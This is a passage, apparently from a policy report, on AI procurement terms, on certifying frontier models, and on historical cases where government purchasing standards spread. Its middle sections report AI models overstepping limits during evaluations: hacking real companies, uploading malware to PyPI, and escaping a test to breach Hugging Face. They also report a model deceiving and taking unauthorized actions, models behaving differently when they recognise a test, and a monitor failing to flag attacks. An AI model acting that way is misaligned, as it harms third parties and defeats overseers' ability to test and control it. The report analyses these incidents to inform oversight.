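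For a small office, the cost may prevent an audit from ever happening. Several towns that use the same model could share an auditor, though the clauses do not provide for this.

A "light" version of the clauses, for AI that is not high-risk, omits the conformity assessment, the quality management system and the audit right, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, expects most purchases to fall under this version. Buyers who have never read the full version may not realize what is missing, and Sanchez-Graells warns that they may ask for too little.

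### One model sold to two buyers

Some differences between buyers' terms only add paperwork, but others can make it impossible for a vendor to serve every buyer with the same copy of a model.

Suppose the Lisbon office and a US military base use the same copy of a model, and the vendor discovers a phrase that makes it reveal private records. Under the EU clauses, the vendor has to fix the problem immediately. Under the President's June memorandum on national security AI, the Pentagon must ensure that no vendor can materially change a system the military depends on without federal approval. Until it gets that approval, the vendor has to break one customer's terms. It might avoid this by filtering the Lisbon office's traffic and leaving the shared model unchanged, but some flaws require changing the model itself.

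Audits could cause a second conflict, because GSA's clause restricts who may see federal data and information about how federal staff use a model. If the vendor keeps all its customers' logs together, an auditor working for the Lisbon office might see a US trade agency's questions about steel.

California and federal officials may also judge the same model behavior differently when they assess bias. A vendor could instruct its model to point out stereotypes in any letter it edits, and describe this to California as a safeguard against harmful bias. A federal tester might count the same remarks as "unsolicited ideological content". The two sets of terms don't contradict each other outright, since a model that treats similar claimants alike could satisfy both.

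Governments can disagree about whether to buy from a vendor at all. Under Order N-5-26, California's chief information security officer reviews new federal designations of companies as supply chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state issues guidance so that its agencies can easily keep buying from the company. A reseller that serves both governments may then have to keep a model out of its Pentagon products while offering it to California, which it can manage with two product lines. If Hegseth's broader ban on doing business with Anthropic had survived in court, the reseller would have had to choose between the Pentagon and California as customers.

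### What can a vendor do?

Vendors can resolve the conflicts over approvals and logs by keeping separate copies of a model for different customers. Anthropic already had a separate set of models for national security customers. With separate copies, a vendor could repair Lisbon's today while the Pentagon tests the fix. But each copy needs its own tests and documentation, and few vendors would do this for a single town. For a milder disagreement, such as that over stereotypes, a different setting for each customer may be enough.

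When buyers differ only in how much they ask for, it is cheaper for a vendor to use one strict version for all of them. The vendor can keep logs for the whole contract, as the EU clauses require, and add California's watermark to every customer's output. It can write the EU's technical documentation once and give the relevant parts to California. Private customers may also want the strict version, since *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the clauses as fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts.

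A vendor can also leave a market, or just the part with stricter requirements. It could sell California an office chatbot but decline the moderate- and high-risk work that might require it to share training data. In Europe, it could refuse any contract with the high-risk clauses and allow only low-risk uses. The vendor would give up some sales, but the offices with the riskiest uses would have fewer models to choose from and less leverage to negotiate over safety.

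## Can a frontier model be certified as a spacecraft or a software system is?

When NASA certifies a capsule or a Pentagon official authorizes software, they assume that the system has a limited job, that engineers know how it can fail, that the design will stay the same after the tests, and that the tests resemble real use. Starliner's clock error shows that these assumptions can be wrong even for a capsule, and they are much less likely to hold for frontier models.

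| Assumption | Crew capsule | Ordinary office software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited job | One kind of trip | A fixed set of functions | Whatever users ask, unless someone restricts it |
| Known ways of failing | Mostly, after years of analysis | Mostly, because engineers can read the code | Only in part |
| Stable design | NASA reviews every change | Regular updates, which engineers can list | A new model may behave differently throughout |
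| Realistic tests | A crewless flight is close to the real thing | A test copy works like the live one | The model may act differently if it thinks it is in a test |

A buyer can do most about the first assumption. NASA certified Crew Dragon for trips to the space station, not for space travel in general. The benefits office could likewise approve one version of a model for summarizing claimants' files, provided the model has no access to outgoing mail. The office would have to decide again before connecting it to the mail system. This approval would cover very little of what the model can do, but the office could gather evidence to support it, whereas nobody can test a model on everything people might ask of it.

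### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the office does want the model to send letters. It gives the model a practice mailbox, runs trials, and never sees it send an unapproved letter. The office wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

If the model fails at a rate of *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual convention, the office can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if this chance is no more than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of clean trials it needs:

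*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The office rounds the answer up. For small failure rates, the answer is about 3 divided by *p*. The last column below shows how long the trials would take if they were run one after another and each lasted ten hours, as a long AI agent task can.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 2 months |
| 1 in 270 | 808 | 11 months |
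| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 3,400 years |

NASA would have needed 404 years to fly 808 missions at two flights a year, so it calculated the risk from the failure rates of parts. A model has no separate parts with known failure rates, but testers can run many copies of it at once. With 100 copies, the office could finish 808 ten-hour trials in less than four days. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, it would have to run 10,000 copies for about four months.

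The office probably needs a lower failure rate than NASA did. NASA's limit applied to each mission, and there are only a few a year. If the office sends 2,700 letters a day and the model gets 1 in 270 wrong, about ten wrong letters go out every day.

The model also has to pass all 808 trials. If it fails once, the office needs about 1,280 trials in total to make the same claim. A vendor can also pass by luck if it submits enough versions. Suppose it submits 20, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 270. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 808 trials, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The office should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested before one passed.

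### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They were not told which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its commercial products.

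Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its environment as a simulation. Researchers then replayed the run from the middle and edited what the model saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

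Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real. It had found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and it assumed the company was part of the exercise. The researchers replayed this run with different clues added.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
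| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A clear statement that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. This is mildly encouraging for a buyer, who can easily write down what a model may not touch. However, the table covers only one model in one situation, and Mythos 5 was much harder to stop.

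A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, concluded after many checks that it had reached a full replica of the internet. It stopped when it recognized its mistake. But when researchers replayed that point, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. The fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. The model tried to quit seven more times and, between attempts, broke into someone else's machine.

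Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the three incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on their statements. A model's explanation of its own behavior is much weaker evidence than an engineer's measurement of a thruster's temperature.

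Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its researchers could not trace it to a single cause. They had seen milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness before, so they did not consider the failures new in kind. A hazard report could therefore have listed these dangers, but it would probably have understated their severity.

A misconfigured test does not explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The OpenAI models that escaped their test and hacked Hugging Face had not been told to target it. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

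Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to hack anything. It also found that the filters on one of its commercial models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the model's judgment than about the risk from the finished product.

### Why clean trials prove less than the formula suggests

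The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the benefits office writes eight practice letters and runs each one 101 times, for a total of 808 trials. If the model always treats the same letter the same way, the office has only eight independent results. Eight clean results rule out only failure rates above about 31%. Opus 4.7's incident is an example of this repetition in a real model, since it consisted of four runs of the same test, and the model attacked the same company in all four.

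The trials also have to resemble the situations the model will face. Anthropic had tested its models on many hacking exercises before release, but never on one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. More exercises of the usual type would not have revealed the problem. The benefits office could make the same mistake if it tested only requests that the model can fulfill, because the dangerous requests are those that are due the same day and have a missing file.

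Some failures are also too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch reliably. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 run in 23,500. This figure mixes many models and tasks, so it is not the failure rate of any one model. If a model did fail at that rate, 808 trials would have about a 3% chance of revealing a failure, and testers would need about 70,000 trials for a 95% chance.

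Attackers make this problem worse because they choose what the model reads. Suppose only one phrase in a million makes the model forward a claimant's files to a stranger. Honest claimants will almost never write it, but a thief who discovers it can put it in every letter, and the model may fail on nearly all of them. When CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for one agent, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. To judge security, a buyer needs to know how much effort it takes to find a phrase that works, which testing on a random sample of letters cannot show.

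### When a model recognizes a test

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation to see how its newer models would behave. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to make the models misbehave, so these rates don't predict how they would behave in an office.

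In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that thought it was in a simulation was correct, which makes the result hard to use. The model might behave well if it knew that real people could get hurt, or it might mistake the benefits office for another exercise.

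A buyer may worry more about the opposite problem, that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic warns that models may do this and that the problem could grow as they become more capable. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for tracking whether models notice that they are in a test and adjust their behavior.

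A long clean record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognizes 90% of the office's trials and always behaves well in those. Then only about 81 of 808 clean trials show how it behaves when it does not recognize a test. Those 81 trials rule out failure rates above about 1 in 28 for that behavior, whereas all 808 would have ruled out rates above 1 in 270. The office cannot make this correction because it does not know how many trials the model recognized.

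More realistic tests help, and the most realistic test is the job itself. The office could have the model draft real letters for a few months while caseworkers check and send each one. It could also include an occasional file that won't open, to see whether the model claims to have read it. NASA's crewed test flights served a similar purpose, though the office can have a person review the model's work before it takes effect.

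### A new version can behave worse

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. The Associated Press story, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), called the decision a delay and reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

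The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that alignment tests can stop a release even when a company has a date in mind, and why approval should not carry over from one version to the next. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If OpenAI had released it, an agency that had approved GPT-6 Astra and accepted GPT-6.1 Astra as a routine update would have received a more capable model that OpenAI itself did not trust.

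Developers release new models much faster than certifiers can assess them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra earlier that September and two more models within weeks. On November 18, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, Google would release more than a dozen others during a nine-month authorization. By contrast, NASA has flown the same capsule design on all twelve of Crew Dragon's regular missions.

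In one respect, though, a model is easier to freeze than a capsule. Its behavior comes from a file of numbers that does not wear out, and every copy is identical. A vendor could keep a tested version available for a year, as long as it also left the surrounding instructions, tools and filters unchanged. But the office would then go without the vendor's latest improvements, including security fixes.

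The office could also shorten the certification. Most of the tests can run automatically overnight. Deciding what to test, reading the documents and arguing about the risk take months, but the office can reuse much of that work when a new version arrives. It could then rerun the old tests, add some for whatever the vendor changed, and have people look closely at the differences.

### Safety cases

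If test results alone cannot establish safety, a vendor can combine them with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "This model will send claimants unapproved letters no more often than the office can tolerate." The author then divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

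- The model rarely tries to send such a letter. The evidence is the practice mailbox.
- If it tries, it cannot succeed. The evidence is a separate program that holds each letter until a caseworker releases it, along with tests of that program.
- If a letter gets out anyway, someone will notice. The evidence is a daily comparison of letters sent with letters approved.

With an argument like this, the office does not have to show by testing alone that the model fails less than once in a million letters. If the model tries to send 1 letter in 1,000 without approval, and the holding program misses 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, one letter in a million goes out unapproved. But this calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, and they may not be if the model is looking for a way around the program.

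OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, is a recent example of a developer adopting the method. It is a set of guidelines for training, not a finished safety case, and it does not cover sale. Under the guidelines, a team would have to write a safety case before starting or continuing a major run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. The case would have three main parts: training the model to behave well, isolating it, and monitoring it in real time.

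OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its own security incident had already undermined the simple argument that a model is safe if it is isolated. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company learned that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors most uses of its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

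The main weakness of a safety case is that it can be persuasive but wrong. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to go ahead, and they choose the claims and the evidence. Engineers can support a claim about a parachute with physics and drop tests, but a claim such as "the monitor will notice" is much harder to establish because it depends on how one model evaluates another.

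Anthropic tested one of its monitors, itself an AI model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A safety case that relied on this monitor would have looked sound until someone tested the monitor on an example that exposed this weakness.

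To address this weakness, OpenAI's guidelines call for another team member to look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report, to which the authors have to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Feakins and colleagues go further and call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

### What carries over from the older regimes

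A buyer of AI cannot copy NASA's limit on the probability of losing a crew, because nobody knows how to calculate a comparable probability for a model's behavior. Several other practices can be applied to AI, and none requires a precise probability.

| Practice | Where it comes from | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | NASA's hazard reports and the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882E | A list of ways the model could harm claimants, with a safeguard for each |
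| Control of changes | NASA's review before each flight | No new version handles claims until it has passed the old tests |
| Independent technical authority | NASA's engineering, safety and medical officials | A tester from outside the office can block the model |
| Recorded waivers | NASA's variances | A signed note explains why the office accepts a missed requirement, and until when |
| A named person who accepts the risk | The Pentagon's authorizing officials | One official signs for the model |

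*Hazard analysis* works for a model if the office starts from the harm instead of the model's inner workings. A letter might go out without approval because the instructions were vague, because a claimant's letter contained a hidden command, or because the model treated the mailbox as fake. The office may not know how likely each cause is, but the program that holds letters would stop the letter in all three cases. As with Starliner's thrusters, the office should check whether one cause could make both the model and its backup fail. A second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning is a poor backup if the same bad argument can mislead both.

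*Control of changes* has to cover how the vendor trains the model, because the customer sees only the finished model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. The training for the other left them out and also penalized unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and customers would probably have liked it too. Anthropic released the second version and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

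NASA would have treated such a choice as a *variance* and compared the risk under each option in writing. The comparison might not have changed Anthropic's decision, since the company had little evidence at the time that the exercises helped. But the next reviewer would have known from it what to watch for after the release. Agencies could keep similar records of their own decisions, such as choosing to use a model for three months even though it misses its accuracy target, while the vendor improves it.

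*Independent technical authority* is the hardest of these practices to arrange inside a company. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security months before the Hugging Face incident, and that the executives told them tests had to move as quickly as possible so models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

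In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that safety staff need to be able to disagree openly and work with outside experts without fear. OpenAI disputes their account and says it did not fire the researchers for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, an employee's veto is less effective if staff think they could be fired for using it. NASA's technical authorities are also employees, but they do not report to the manager who needs the launch to go ahead.

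An outside investigator is better protected. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. But METR was brought in after the incidents, whereas NASA's officials have to approve a capsule before anyone flies on it.

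The last practice is to have *a named person accept the risk*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August, a group of leaders recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The newer training guidelines are more specific, because they make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety case.

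None of these people can accept the risk for the benefits office. They decide whether the company should train or release a model, usually without knowing which files an agency will give it or whose payments depend on the result. The official who signs for the office knows this, but has to learn about the model's failures from the vendor. The official should therefore list in the approval the version, use and permissions they considered, and the approval should lapse if any of these changes.

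## When have government purchasing terms become the standard for everyone?

A purchasing contract binds only the companies that sign it, but government purchasing terms have sometimes spread to sales to other customers. Those terms became de facto standards, which most companies in an industry follow although most aren't legally required to. Other terms never spread beyond government, and some agencies avoided the products they had been told to buy.

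### Computers that go to sleep

In 1992, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that each used no more than 30 watts when idle, about 70% less than in normal use. Laptops already had circuits that did something similar to save their batteries, so the technology was not the main obstacle. ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) reports that manufacturers said customers weren't asking for this feature, and that one company's marketing department had told its developers not to bother.

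On April 21, 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy Energy Star computers. In the order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), he called the government the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. But the Alliance to Save Energy later put federal purchases at only about 10% of all sales of energy-consuming products.

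Manufacturers had paid little attention to the label until the order, according to Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*. Manufacturers then "scrambled to modify their products" to avoid losing federal sales, or private sales if other buyers followed the government. By the end of 1994, customers could choose from more than 2,000 models. The table shows the label's share of US shipments, using data from the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012).

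| Year | Computers | Monitors | Printers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 41% | 19% | 80% |
| 1995 | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| 1998 | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| 1999 | 47% | 48% | 100% |
| 2000 | 86% | 95% | 100% |

The drop in 1999 probably came from a stricter requirement, since the EPA has tightened its limits several times. If so, most of the industry met it within a year.

President Bush repeated the approach in 2001 by telling agencies to buy devices that use no more than one watt on standby, where practical. The Energy Department agreed on a single test method with manufacturers and published their results in a database that any customer could use. The database grew from 80 products in early 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later. Harris and colleagues, some of whom worked on the program, estimated that compliance typically cost between nothing and a dollar per device.

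These figures do not show how much the purchasing orders achieved. Clinton's order applied only to purchases after October 18, 1993, yet 41% of the computers shipped that year already had the label. Every manufacturer also faced the order at the same time, so there are no unaffected companies to compare them with.

### Green buildings in California

City governments provide a better test, because some adopt a purchasing rule while similar cities nearby do not. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Most of these rules specified LEED, a nonprofit's rating system that awards points for features ranging from bike racks to the cleanup of polluted land. Simcoe and Toffel examined whether private developers, who were exempt from the rules, built more LEED buildings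 anyway.

The cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so any difference in a simple comparison could have reflected local taste rather than the rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 of them with 180 cities of similar size where a similar share of cars were Toyota Priuses. The matched groups were also alike in income, education and the number of solar installations.

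For each year a rule was in force, private developers in cities with a rule registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities did. That is about 30% of the average total of 7.4 private registrations per city between 2001 and 2008.

Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that had no green-building purchasing rule but neighbored a city with one to 291 matched cities. They found 0.15 more private registrations a year in the neighboring cities, or about 12% of the average total there. Looking at neighbors matters because officials who liked green buildings might also have given private green projects quicker permits, which would make the purchasing rule look more effective than it was in their own city. They could not have done this in the next city.

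When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time, their estimate of the increase after a city adopted a rule was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The increase in neighboring cities could still be distinguished from chance, perhaps because there were more of these cities.

The rules likely worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects had little reason to study for the LEED exam without clients who wanted LEED buildings, and developers had little reason to plan such buildings without architects who knew the system. A city that needed a new city hall became the architects' first client. Cities with a rule gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than the matched cities, though this result was only marginally significant. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which is evidence against the rules having worked mainly as publicity.

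Conditions in California also favored the spread of LEED. Governments account for about a quarter of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and owners of LEED offices could charge 3% to 5% more rent. LEED was just emerging as the leading standard, so developers had little invested in a rival system. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result in a mature market where the government buys less.

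### Encryption that a laboratory has checked

Private buyers may also adopt a government requirement because it comes with a test they could not easily run themselves. A bank can see whether a computer goes to sleep, but it cannot see whether the computer's encryption works, because badly encrypted data looks as scrambled as well-encrypted data.

Under FIPS 140, the federal standard for encryption products, a vendor takes its cryptographic module (the hardware or software that does the encrypting) to an accredited private laboratory, which tests it against published requirements. NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. Agencies that need encryption must buy a validated module. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted with an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plain text.

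FIPS 140-2 was already a de facto international standard by 2003, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS 140-2 now gets international respect* (2003). Laboratories had validated about 300 products by then. The British government had chosen the standard to protect citizens' personal data, and European banks, Visa and Boeing recognized it. NIST had helped by keeping language specific to the US government out of the text. The program has now validated more than 5,000 modules.

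Private bodies have since written the standard into their own rules. The CA/Browser Forum is an industry group that sets rules for digital certificates. Since June 2023, it has required software companies to keep the keys they use to sign their programs in hardware that meets FIPS 140-2 at level 2 or an alternative standard, according to Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022).

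The federal share of the encryption market is hard to establish, but vendors had a good reason to make one version for everybody. A single module can go into hundreds of products, which spreads the cost of testing it. The main drawback is that validation is slow. NIST began validating modules under the next version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2020, and in 2024 it started issuing two-year interim validations to work through a backlog.

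### Air bags and the law

Two federal orders for cars with air bags in the 1980s came to less than 0.1% of the US new-car market, though air bags are sometimes cited as another success for government purchasing. For the 1985 model year, GSA and the road-safety regulator NHTSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side air bags. GSA ordered 1,500 more in 1987 for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987). Americans were buying around ten million new cars a year.

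Private buyers got air bags mainly because of a regulation. In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered that all new cars have driver-side air bags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Chrysler made air bags standard on six car lines in 1988, but it was preparing for the 1989 deadline, which would have applied even if GSA had bought no Tempos.

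The purchases were more useful as a trial. NHTSA counted 167 crashes in which the air bags in its test fleets inflated and knew of none in which they failed to work as designed. Air bags also inflated twice without a crash. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* covers 112 of the crashes, in which 103 drivers had minor injuries or none. This evidence could reassure carmakers and the public about a device that the law was about to make common.

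### The Orange Book

In August 1983, the Pentagon published security criteria for commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The Orange Book had seven ratings, from D for minimal protection up to A1. A system rated C2 had to record what users did and control who could open each file. From B1 upward, systems also needed mandatory controls, which labeled every file with its classification and stopped people from copying Secret material, even from files they had written themselves, to a place where uncleared users could read it.

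The program's designers expected vendors to earn a C2 rating and then work their way up, and they thought commercial customers would want mandatory controls too. Lipner, who had reviewed the original criteria, describes how this went wrong in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Companies had little use for labels such as Secret, and an experimental military email system with mandatory controls was almost unusable. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had achieved B2 or higher. Digital Equipment canceled its own attempt that year because it thought the market was too small.

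The evaluations were also unpredictable. An early draft gave an IBM security product as an example of C2, but evaluators later rated it C1. Vendors and evaluators argued over what the criteria meant in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. In one entry, "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant.

The government then lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, and the features that C2 required are now common everywhere. Between 1984 and 1998, the program completed 76 evaluations, including repeat evaluations of the same products, but only 15 were at B2 or above.

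Lipner calls the program a failure if its aim was a good supply of highly secure systems, but sees a stronger case for success if the aim was to get basic security features into ordinary products, though vendors might have added the C2 features anyway. Federal demand was too small to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. Other countries also set up rival schemes, so vendors had to pay for two evaluations until an international system, the Common Criteria, replaced the separate schemes. Lipner thinks the program's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, though the international cooperation it led to may change that in the long run.

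### GOSIP, Ada and Clipper

The Orange Book at least had the support of the agencies that needed its strictest ratings, but GOSIP lacked even that. GOSIP was a federal version of OSI, a family of international standards for connecting computers. Representatives of 19 government organizations began planning it in 1986. According to the *GOSIP Overview*, federal agencies had to specify it from August 1990 when they bought new networks or made major upgrades.

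Many agencies already used TCP/IP, the technology behind the internet, and it worked. According to a history quoted by Purvy (2022) in *GOSIP & compliance*, an email discussion among people who had worked on early networks, administrators kept running TCP/IP because the rule covered only what agencies bought, not what they used. Private demand for OSI was no better. Crocker (2022), who managed a team that developed both TCP/IP and OSI software, recalls in the same discussion that Europe was the center of enthusiasm for OSI and yet a major source of his company's TCP/IP revenue. Tech Monitor reported that the Commerce Department eventually proposed to drop the requirement and let agencies use internet standards.

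The Pentagon had more control over Ada, a programming language it had commissioned for its own software. It required Ada for new weapons software from 1987, but managers could obtain waivers. Commercial programmers mostly preferred C and its relatives, which had cheaper tools and more people who knew them. Personal computers had by then greatly enlarged the software market, leaving the military a small customer. The Pentagon dropped the mandate in 1997, although Ada survives in aircraft and railway systems.

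The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on April 16, 1993, five days before the Energy Star order. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. The administration hoped federal purchases would make the chip cheap and popular. Private customers had no reason to want a phone the government could unlock, and they could buy encryption it couldn't unlock. Few bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

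### What separates the successes from the failures

The table leaves out air bags because a law required them or an alternative. It lists the Orange Book's lower and higher ratings separately because their results were so different.

| Case | Measurable requirement | Test that private buyers can reuse | Cheap to give everyone the same version | Agencies refused other products | Spread to private buyers |
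|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vendors expected it | Yes |
| FIPS 140 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rule | Yes |
| LEED | Yes | Yes | No | Largely | Yes |
| Orange Book, C2 | In part | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | In part | Yes | No | No | No |
| GOSIP | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | Often not | In a few industries |
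| Clipper | Yes | No, the design was secret | No | No | No |

A measurable requirement helps a government's purchasing terms become the standard, but most of the terms that failed to spread had one too. Ada, for example, had an official test for compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run. Anyone could use a compiler that had passed, but most commercial programmers didn't want to.

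The cost of a single version separates the cases better, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a manufacturer sells *N* computers a year, *G* of them to the government. A feature the government requires adds *c* dollars to each computer, and keeping a separate government model costs *F* dollars a year. If private customers will pay nothing extra for the feature, the manufacturer saves money by giving it to everyone when

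*c* × (*N* − *G*) < *F*

In an invented example, a company sells a million computers a year, 100,000 of them to the government, and making a separate government model would cost $3 million a year. If a feature the government requires costs less than about $3.33 per computer, adding it to the other 900,000 computers costs less than making a separate model, so everyone gets it. Every computer would therefore get a sleep mode that costs $1, but if the government required security controls that cost $50, the company would make a separate government model or stop selling to the government.

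The government's share makes little difference to this choice. If it bought half of the million computers, the limit would rise only to $6. A larger share does make a vendor less willing to give up government sales altogether, which is the choice Digital faced in 1990. This explains how the government could help get sleep modes into most computers even though it was too small a customer to get mandatory controls into ordinary ones.

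Private demand changes the calculation, because whatever customers will pay for a feature offsets its cost. For Clipper, that amount was probably negative.

LEED does not fit this account. A developer cannot reuse a city library's design for an office block, so each LEED building adds its own costs, including roughly $30,000 in extra design work and paperwork for a typical project. The standard spread anyway because architects learned to use it on city projects and private developers could then hire them. The condition should therefore be broader, requiring only that the government's purchase make the same choice cheap or easy for the next buyer. Selling everyone a single version is one way to do this, and creating a supply of trained people is another.

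GOSIP might have spread in a similar way, since its purpose was also to give vendors a first customer. But its potential users had already settled on TCP/IP, and a network is of little use if the people you want to reach are on another one. A large buyer can establish a standard while others are waiting for someone to go first, but doing so is much harder once they have adopted a different one.

A government's refusal to buy noncompliant products influences vendors mostly by shaping what they expect. Computer makers changed their products in 1993 because they believed they would otherwise lose sales, even though the Alliance to Save Energy was still recommending better tracking and enforcement of energy-efficient purchasing years later. Administrators who ignored GOSIP gave vendors reason to believe they could keep selling products that didn't comply.

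Eight rows are too few to prove any of this. The well-known cases are also probably more extreme than the typical purchasing rule, which few people outside the agency notice.

### Standards that spread without working

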